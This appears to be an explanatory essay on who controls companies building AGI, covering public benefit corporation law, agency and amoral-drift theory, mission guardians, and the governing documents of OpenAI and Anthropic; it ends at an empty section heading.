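# Who Controls the Companies Building AGI, and Whose Goals They Serve

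## The five groups with a claim on an AGI company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although companies and contracts define it differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are among the few large companies trying to build it. They are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest level of capability. Their shareholders, directors, staff and customers do not always want the same thing from them.

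An AGI company might have to decide whether its staff should keep using a powerful model it has just trained to write code and run experiments before the safety tests are finished.

OpenAI faced a similar situation in the summer of 2026, though it concerned training rather than use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its own safety rules. It had also just had an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its monitoring, and both the pause and its length were its own choice. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

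Executives usually make such decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative ultimately decides whether the model is safe to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Both accounts concern release and may not cover internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model before release or with no release at all.

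The duty to inform outsiders mostly covers general documents. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York law requires developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which evaluate the capabilities and risks of their frontier models. (New York's law takes effect in January 2027.) Someone who reads both may still not learn that staff were recently using a model before its tests were finished.

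The board of directors can block the decision by instructing the chief executive or appointing a new one. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's thresholds. Shareholders cannot give such an order. They can choose directors, complain, sell their shares or sue, but all of these may take longer than the tests.

Employees can object to a company's decisions but can't veto them. OpenAI staff worried in emails that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, and the company ignored their warnings, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Employees' leverage comes from their scarcity. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) observed that skilled AI workers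 were hard to hire and replace, which made managers more willing to accept their demands. They expected this advantage to fade if the supply of talent grew or demand for it shrank.

Governments can pass laws and are also customers, but being a customer does not always give them power. The online law journal Just Security described the US government as dependent on an AI company with which it was openly at odds. Other customers can buy elsewhere, but they cannot refuse to buy a model that the company uses only internally. Cihon and colleagues noted that the largest AI companies can often dictate terms to the firms that deal with them.

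Founders and executives can belong to several of these groups at once. A founder may also run the company, sit on its board and hold a large block of its votes, and so be on several sides of the same dispute. Anthropic's founders, for instance, hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors. The directors are ultimately responsible for the company, set its strategy and appoint the chief executive, who runs it day to day. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders rather than for their own gain.

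Many American companies register in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely decide what that loyalty requires. In July 2026 the state's Court of Chancery restated the rule, which two practising lawyers, Greco and Guarnera (2026), summarise in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Directors of an ordinary company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and other people's interests count only as a means to that end. A board that stops staff from using the half-tested model can therefore defend its decision by arguing that an accident would ruin the shareholders, but not, in principle, by arguing that it gave up their money to protect strangers.

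Shareholders have less power over a company than they appear to. Cihon and colleagues cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which won only 76 board seats in total. Shareholder resolutions are generally advisory, and companies may still resist them. In 2019 and 2020, Amazon's shareholders proposed resolutions about the sale of its facial recognition service to governments. The US securities regulator stopped Amazon from blocking a vote, but both resolutions failed.

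Multi-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others or none at all, can weaken outside investors further. Suppose a founder holds ten of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other ninety, with one vote each. The founder then casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, and can outvote everyone else. When Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021, Alphabet's founders held most of the votes without owning most of the shares, and Facebook, now Meta, had a similar structure. Investors asked Alphabet to create a board committee on societal risk, but the proposal failed, partly because the founders did not support it.

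### Formal and effective control

Everything in that chain is formal control, the legal right to make or block a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to get one's way, with or without a legal right to it.

The two diverged at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees had no vote on his dismissal or return, but they revolted. Investors, including Microsoft, pressed for his return, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

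It is less clear what the directors lost. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that they thought Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI but achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because he stayed while they and several safety-minded researchers left. This assumes that safety was their motive, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust instead.

Effective control is also harder to observe, because it can be exercised through a threat to resign, which may stay private, whereas a shareholder vote is recorded. Formal rights still matter when nobody uses them, because a chief executive who knows the board can fire them has a reason to consult it.

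### The law of public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the formal part of the arrangement by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute assigns no weights to these interests, so a board may stop work on the half-tested model for the sake of people outside the company, or weigh the same interests and continue.

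The July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, was the first written decision on how this duty applies when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, accepted financing from two existing lenders that would raise their combined share of its common stock from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued. When control of an ordinary company is sold, its directors must seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a PBC do not have to pursue that goal alone, and it dismissed the claim.

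The directors won because the statute sets a low standard. A director who balances the three interests satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera point out that the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price, not how the directors had weighed the other interests. The case therefore confirms that directors may give weight to the public, but leaves open what would happen to directors who gave it none.

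A court can only settle that if someone brings a case, and the Delaware Code restricts who can sue. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The lower figure is $2 million for any listed company worth more than $100 million, so that much stock would be enough at a listed frontier developer. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made many more investors eligible to sue.

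Customers and the public cannot sue the board for neglecting the company's mission, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or the company's effect on them. A customer can still sue over a broken contract, and an injured person can sue under other laws. They may not even learn how the company judges its own record. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it must publish that report only if its certificate or bylaws require it. By default, a director who fails to balance the required interests, but has no conflict of interest, is not considered to have acted in bad faith or disloyally. The company's certificate can therefore spare directors from paying damages for that failure.

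The form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", a phrase quoted in a TIME article on Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards "outsized discretion" to counterbalance the pressure for profit. That discretion makes the choice of directors matter more, and the main developers differ most in who chooses them.

| Developer | Legal form | Who ultimately controls the board | Source |
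|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director and holds 26% of the equity | Stokel-Walker |
| Anthropic | PBC, publicly traded | Divided: the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of seven directors, and the founders' votes control the other three seats | Stokel-Walker |
| Alphabet | Ordinary company with multi-class shares | The founders, through a majority of votes (2021 position) | Cihon and colleagues |
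| Meta | Ordinary company with multi-class shares | Its founder, in a similar way (2021 position) | Cihon and colleagues |

### Unclear goals, unclear authority and unclear facts

Someone who complains that nobody knows who controls these companies may have any of three problems in mind.

A company's stated goals are weak evidence of its actual goals. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 active AGI projects from public sources. More than half stated humanitarian goals. Few named profit as an aim, although many were working towards a commercial product, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that profit might still be one of their aims. A PBC's duty to balance three interests does little to clarify its goals, because the interests have no set weights.

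Authority can be unclear even when everyone shares a goal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting deployment as a common element of companies' safety frameworks. Such a condition is of limited use until someone is responsible for declaring that it has been met. In the opening example, a rule about who may release a model doesn't settle who may tell colleagues to stop using it.

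The facts can also be unclear. People may agree that safety comes first and that the chief executive decides, and still not know whether the tests were any good. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies need not make much public. Insiders may lack facts too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, which suggests that the practice was not yet settled.

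Separating these problems helps because they need different remedies. A clearer mission statement does not help a director who never sees the test results, and an auditor who reports those results cannot decide which of two bodies has the authority to act on them.

### Why the question matters more for AGI

Shareholders, managers and staff quarrel in every industry. When a bad decision about an ordinary product hurts people, they can often respond in time: buyers leave, the injured sue, or a regulator orders a recall. AGI could harm people who never bought anything, possibly on a scale that leaves no time to respond. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that whoever controls an AGI could use it to seize power, or that people could fail to control it at all, which some scholars think could lead to human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that the costs markets do not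 handle well include the risks of autonomous models and threats to national security.

Competition makes this harder. Each developer has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, even though all would be better off if nobody did. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2016 game-theoretic analysis in which the danger rises when there are more projects, when they are closely matched, and when each strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's. The strength of that preference depends on whose goals a company serves.

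People worried about a race to build AGI before they worried about companies building it. Fitzgerald and colleagues find the earlier worry in work by Bill Joy in 2000 and Carl Shulman in 2009. In 2011 Baum and co-authors asked AGI experts to compare corporations, open-source communities and the US military as places to build AGI, and the experts disagreed. In 2017 Ben Goertzel objected to large corporations in particular, arguing that they concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their own favour. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) was the first survey of who was building AGI and why. It counted 45 projects, most of them academic or corporate. By the 2020 update, about half were in private corporations. The update warned that such projects could put profit ahead of safety and the public interest, and described an "urgent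 need" to attend to their corporate governance.

Scholars still disagree about how much corporate governance can achieve. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would let companies build AGI if they had shareholders all over the world, stronger internal governance and rules set by government. But the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whom Board Agenda quoted after the OpenAI dismissal, thinks good corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

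## What economic theory predicts about a company with two goals

The law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against the public interest but doesn't specify what they should do when the two conflict. Economists started with a simpler case, a company that everyone agrees should make money for its owners, and argued that even then the people in charge would often pursue something else.

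### Delegation and its costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage someone else (the agent) to do work that includes making some decisions for them. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal wants. Shareholders and managers are the standard example, but Jensen and Meckling thought the problem arose at every level of a firm, and in universities, cooperatives and government bureaus too, so a company that gave up profit altogether would still have it.

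"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of delegating work to someone with different goals into three parts. Suppose a board has forbidden staff to use a half-tested model, but the head of research wants results. The board can pay people to check the computer logs, which is a monitoring cost. The head of research can pay an outside evaluator to hold the access keys as a guarantee of good behaviour, which is a bonding cost. Some forbidden use will probably still happen, because perfect compliance is rarely affordable, and the board's loss from it is the residual loss.

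A manager who owns only part of a company has more reason to spend its money on a pet project than a sole owner does. A sole owner who spends $1 million this way loses the full $1 million, whereas a manager who owns 2 per cent of the shares loses only $20,000. Jensen and Meckling concluded that a firm will be worth less when its manager has outside shareholders than when its manager is the sole owner. The pet project could be a safety programme that the shareholders do not want, or a race to be the first to build AGI.

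All these remedies assume a principal who can hire, pay and dismiss the agent. The public has no contract with an AI company that gives it these powers. Public safety affects the company's decisions only if a director, employee, customer or regulator presses for it, and each of them is also an imperfect agent.

Jensen and Meckling would have objected to asking what goal an AGI company has, because they held that the firm "is not an individual". They saw it as a legal fiction that connects many contracts between people with conflicting objectives, and they compared its behaviour to that of a market. On this view, the release of a model can be like the price of wheat, an outcome that no one person chose. That would explain how a company full of worried people can still hurry, though it is less convincing where one person can order the release.

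### Why rewards for speed crowd out safety

A principal who cannot watch an agent can try paying for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were accurate and the teachers responded strongly to money.

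Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof concerns a builder remodelling a house, who divides attention between work that nobody can measure, such as care over details, and work that the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance, and both kinds of work are equally tiring. With any bonus, an hour of measurable work earns extra money and an hour of unmeasurable work earns nothing, so the builder does only the measurable work. If a house remodelled without care is worthless however promptly it is finished, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

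An AI company can count its releases, users and revenue, but it can't easily count the accidents its staff prevented. Bonuses for shipping products would therefore tend to draw attention away from checking them. Paying people for passing safety tests may not help much, since the tests cover only some of the dangers and staff may learn to pass them without making the products safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

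The argument is weaker when safety work and commercial work help each other. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and probably also sells better, so rewarding sales may encourage some safety research. Rewarding sales should most strongly crowd out safety work whose only effect on sales is to delay them, such as another month of testing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways around the problem. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the unmeasurable ones in another, with weak incentives. It can also use rules in place of rewards. An AI company that followed this advice would pay its safety staff a flat salary and forbid anyone to release a model without their approval, though the product team would still have a strong incentive to pressure them to give it.

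### Who decides the cases that nobody foresaw

Rules also can't cover every case. A safety framework may list biological weapons and cyberattacks but omit a danger that nobody foresaw. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every right is expensive, so it can make sense for one party to buy all the residual rights. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this purchase.

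The other party loses those rights, which weakens its incentives. A safety team that expects to be overruled in every unforeseen case has less reason to spend a year preparing for one. But if the safety team held all the residual rights, the product team might hesitate to start anything ambitious. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* treats control as a good with a best allocation. Sometimes one owner should have all of it, and sometimes several should share it. He developed the idea with Grossman and later with the economist John Moore.

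A short list of prohibitions therefore matters less than who decides the cases it doesn't cover. In a public benefit corporation, the directors have much of that power, called residual control, because the statute leaves them to balance the two goals. Residual control should matter more for AGI than for most products because AGI is likely to produce more unforeseen cases. The theory gives little guidance on who should have this control when the people most at risk are not parties to any of the contracts.

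### Amoral drift

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the rules of society. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales agreed that the owners' wishes should count but argued that owners want more than money. Many shareholders give to charity or pay extra for an electric car, and they may want their companies to make similar sacrifices.

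Friedman's supporters can reply that the company should earn the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where a shareholder can give as easily as a company can. They reject it when profit and harm come from the same act and nobody can cheaply undo the harm. In their example, Walmart may do more good by refusing to sell high-capacity gun magazines than its shareholders would by giving the profits to a gun-control campaign. A dangerous AI model could be a similar case, since shareholders could not use their dividends to recall it.

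Even shareholders who would vote for restraint may sell their company to a buyer who will abandon that restraint. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if its managers are careful and $110 million if they are careless, but carelessness does $30 million of harm to other people. After subtracting that harm, the careless company is worth $80 million to society, $20 million less than the careful one.

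The careful policy could win a vote. Let *λ* be the weight a shareholder puts on harm to others, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it as much as their own losses. The shareholder prefers care if 100 > 110 − 30*λ* (in millions of dollars), that is, if *λ* is above one third.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $105 for every share, whether or not the bid succeeds. The bidder also announces that if it gets more than half the shares, it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $102.

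| A small shareholder's choice | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $105 a share, and can buy back at $100 | $105 a share |
| Keep | $100 a share | $102 a share |

Shareholders make more money by selling, whether or not the bid succeeds. A person with a hundred shares out of a million also knows that their decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, and so feels hardly any responsibility for the harm. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds, even though most of them might have voted against it. The old shareholders and the bidder each gain $5 million, but other people lose $30 million, so society is $20 million worse off.

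Hart and Zingales call this pressure towards profit "amoral drift". There is no similar pressure in the other direction, because a bidder who paid $110 million for the careless company and reformed it would own a company worth $100 million. People who want the reform would prefer that someone else take the $10 million loss.

The result depends on the assumption that people feel responsible for what they decide but not for what they fail to prevent. Hart and Zingales also tried other assumptions. A person who felt guilty about failing to act might buy the careless company and reform it. With these numbers, though, even someone who counted the harm in full would do so only if they already owned more than a third of the company. The drift is much weaker if shareholders consider what would happen if everybody sold. Anyone with a *λ* above one sixth would then refuse the $105.

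American law also blocks much of this route. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and that poison pills, a takeover defence, in effect require a bidder to win a vote first. They thought some drift would continue because directors and fund managers believed, mistakenly in their view, that the law required them to maximise shareholder value. The Court of Chancery's July 2026 statement of the rule suggests that this belief was largely correct for directors of ordinary Delaware companies.

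However, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some that pressed companies to do things that might reduce their market value.

Competition can make it easier or harder for shareholders to choose careful production. If careless rivals drive prices so low that careful production is unprofitable, careless production earns little too, so shareholders give up less profit by refusing it. The choice is harder with only two competitors, because a careful company may lose the whole market to a careless one, which will do the harm anyway. Hart and Zingales did not settle whether it is then acceptable for the careful company to do the harm itself. A cautious AI developer in a race faces a similar question.

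### Changing who chooses the directors

Hart and Zingales doubt most of the options open to a founder who wants a company to stay careful after selling it. A charter could require care, but nobody can describe in advance what care will mean. A broader mission statement leaves the details to the directors, whose business decisions courts seldom overturn. For that reason, Hart and Zingales were unsure in 2017 whether the benefit corporation would work. They preferred to let shareholders vote on major policies, which helps only if enough shareholders want the company to be careful.

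Another approach is to trust the board to look after everyone the company affects, including workers, customers and neighbours. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, endorsed this "stakeholder" view in 2019. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita disputed it in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Their argument, as summarised in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), is that investors appoint the directors of for-profit companies and the directors' pay often depends on the share price. Directors therefore have good reason to favour shareholders when interests conflict, whatever the company says about its purpose. If this is right, a duty to balance interests will change little unless someone other than investors chooses the directors.

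OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a mission guardian, a body outside the investors' control, the power to appoint most or all of its board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies were then private and had no large group of small shareholders who might be tempted by profit. The pressure for profit came from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and whom the company can't do without.

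Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce engineers and computing power, so they offer shares as well. An employee paid only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails. An employee with shares also gains if the gamble succeeds. In February 2024, OpenAI staff sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so their holdings had nearly tripled in value. Staff with that much at stake can also leave together, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, shares strongly reward the part of the company's performance that the market can measure.

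The chapter considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety targets. Such awards usually run for three years, but some dangers may take much longer to appear. Whoever measures safety would also have great influence over everyone's pay. The chapter also considers bonds that a company would not have to repay if it keeps to its mission. These would let it pay staff in cash, but few investors may want to buy them.

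This explanation fits the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, but the chapter's account of what happened there is explicitly speculative. The staff may have wanted to protect the value of their shares. They may also have trusted Altman, or feared that the company and its mission would collapse without him.

### Guardians who do too much

Under the superstakeholder theory, guardians fail because they give in. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique and add the opposite danger, that guardians may do too much. Guardians choose their own successors, so investors cannot remove them. A company also cannot reward them for success, because nobody can measure how much it has benefited humanity. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". In Jensen and Meckling's terms, nobody can monitor them or hold them to a bond.

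Guardians who cost investors money may be doing what the mission requires, so Fried and Reiter say they have failed only if they also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They think this happened at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's after 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023. These are the only two firms they could find with investors, a mission sharply at odds with profit, and guardians whom the investors could not dismiss. Anthropic's guardians are less secure, because a large enough majority of stockholders can remove them. Fried and Reiter expect this "kill switch" to prevent disasters for investors but also to make the guardians more timid.

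Two cases are little evidence, and OpenAI counts as one only if its directors dismissed Altman over safety, which Fried and Reiter concede is uncertain. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's had also worked with its owner for about two decades without an open break. OpenAI's guardians are accountable in principle, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if the guardians neglect the mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the means or the political strength to do so.

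The best argument for guardians is that they can stop a project from inside the company before it does harm, while legislators can't foresee every danger and may be slow to act. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians at AI companies could benefit society for this reason, but they do not claim to know whether OpenAI should have them.

A guardian doesn't have to be right every time, either. In the example above, blocking a harmful change saves society $20 million, while blocking a harmless change that would have added $10 million of profit costs $10 million. A guardian that can't always tell them apart still does more good than damage if more than a third of the changes it blocks are harmful, and the required share falls as the possible harm grows. This assumes that blocking works. Fried and Reiter worry that the staff will take the project to a rival, which would hurt the company without preventing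 the harm. They think guardians at one or two companies will achieve little while the rest have none.

Another argument for stakeholder boards also rests on incomplete contracts. Workers and suppliers may spend years adapting to one company, and no contract fully protects them if the company later exploits their dependence. A board that considers their interests can make them more willing to take that risk. But this argument gives little reason to protect strangers whom a model might harm, because it concerns only the company's partners.

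Evidence from Europe gives some support for using guardians. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that foundation-owned companies have been fairly profitable and seem to be socially valuable. They do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but think of themselves as owners. Fried and Reiter reply that the best-known examples avoid the hardest conflict. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk needs the company's profits to pay for medical research, and the trust that controls the chocolate company Hershey needs Hershey's profits to run a school. By contrast, OpenAI's guardians may have to stop the company from making money.

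### Predictions that evidence could test

If takeovers and dispersed shareholders cause the drift, a company should become less careful after it lists its shares, especially if investors can replace the board. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 allows a comparison of its conduct before and after, but the comparison will be hard to interpret because competition was already changing that conduct. Fried and Reiter cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one as good or better. Anthropic was still private then, so takeover bids can hardly explain the change.

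The superstakeholder theory implies that employees with large unsold shareholdings should resist costly safety decisions more than colleagues who have sold their shares or never had any. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI is a poor test of this because nearly everyone there joined it. Following the same employees before and after they sell would be a better test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that teams with bonuses for launching products should spend less time on checks that nobody measures. Testing these predictions requires records of individual pay and working time, which companies seldom publish.

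Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. This is easy to check by counting the firms that do, but the count would mainly show what founders and investors are willing to accept. It could not show whether such guardians are good for everyone else.

Theory is least helpful on companies whose founders hold most of the votes. No bidder can take over such a company without the founder's consent, and other shareholders can't outvote the founder, so the mechanism behind amoral drift does not apply. In Hart and Zingales's model, the outcome depends on the founder's *λ*. With the numbers above, the founder keeps the company careful only if *λ* is over one third. The model takes *λ* as given and provides no way to determine it for a particular founder.

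It also assumes that everyone knows how much harm carelessness will do, but AI developers disagree about this. A founder who expected $5 million of harm instead of $30 million would think the careless company worth $105 million to society and the careful one $100 million, and would choose carelessness even with a *λ* of 1. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether the founder was selfish or expected less harm.

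## What OpenAI's governing documents say

No founder can outvote everyone else at OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors, so its promises matter a great deal. It made most of them in October 2025, after two state attorneys general had pressed OpenAI to drop an earlier plan.

### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. *An Open Letter*, by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, quotes OpenAI's charitable purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

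By 2019 the directors had concluded that donations would not pay for their plans. They moved the business and its staff into a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fried and Reiter explain that the new company was a "capped profit" company, in which investors and employees could receive profits only up to a certain multiple of their investment and the nonprofit would get the rest. Under a tenfold cap, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $100 million. OpenAI also told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

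In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that had no profit cap. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education, but it would have lost control of the business. Money was apparently part of the motive, because the investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

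Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. But in a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was "fully compliant" with its obligations and that a fair account of the facts would refute its critics' claims.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

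| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| Whether the mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| The nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
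| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | No special provision | The company, subject to the controls above |

The warrant is a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot work out whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

The nonprofit gains from the new structure if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably loses if AGI makes the company extremely profitable, which is the outcome the profit caps were meant for. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff receive $300 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion in profit, the nonprofit would have received about $4 billion under the old structure and would receive $52 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at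 least $1.7 trillion under the old structure and would receive $520 billion under the new one, plus whatever the warrant adds.

### Who owns the shares and who picks the directors

When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 per cent.

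These percentages say little about control. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation had ceded "74% control", but 74 per cent is the share of the equity it does not own. Its power to appoint and remove directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, and lasts as long as it holds even one Class N share. Microsoft's larger stake gives it no such right. (Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but Anthropic's carries no vote. The shared name is a coincidence that can badly mislead anyone comparing the two companies.)

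Other shareholders can also remove directors. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. On the October 2025 holdings, and assuming one vote per share, they would need about 49 per cent of the company's stock. Shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held only 47 per cent, so nobody could have used this power without Microsoft. Fried and Reiter think the power has little effect because the Foundation would fill the empty seats, but Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

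The Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and still choose the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) presents this as a risk that few investors know about. After such a sale, the Foundation would have less reason to favour profit over the mission, but it would control the company without sharing in the other shareholders' gains.

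The Foundation would also keep several vetoes, listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that vote on directors (with an exception for some Class B stock). Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

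### The mission and the safety clause

California's agreement and Delaware's "Statement of No Objection" impose nearly the same conditions. Both require the Foundation to keep its existing mission and the company to share it.

Critics say that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission. One critic, Ebrahim, told Fortune that the changes put profit ahead of the safety of its products. From 2019 OpenAI described its mission as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity", but it has since removed the word "safe". The legal wording seems to have changed less than the public wording. *An Open Letter* quoted the nonprofit's purpose in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, and the quoted phrase did not include "safe" either. The new certificate of incorporation adds that the company "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely, which permits safety work but does not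 require it.

The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter and follow its principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise is missing from the certificate and so does not legally bind the company.

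A much stronger clause requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. This overrides the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance three interests. For example, if directors treat staff's continued use of a half-tested model as a safety issue, they may not consider the money the model would earn when deciding whether to allow it. The certificate also protects directors from liability for obeying the clause. On everything else, including lobbying, they must still balance the three interests.

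The certificate does not define safety, as Bracy notes, so it is unclear which decisions the clause covers. Fried and Reiter expect safety issues to arise in so many AI projects that directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. But the clause could also turn out to be narrow, because in practice the directors will usually be the first to decide whether a question concerns safety. If they classify a launch date as a commercial matter, for example, profit becomes a consideration again.

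### The Safety and Security Committee

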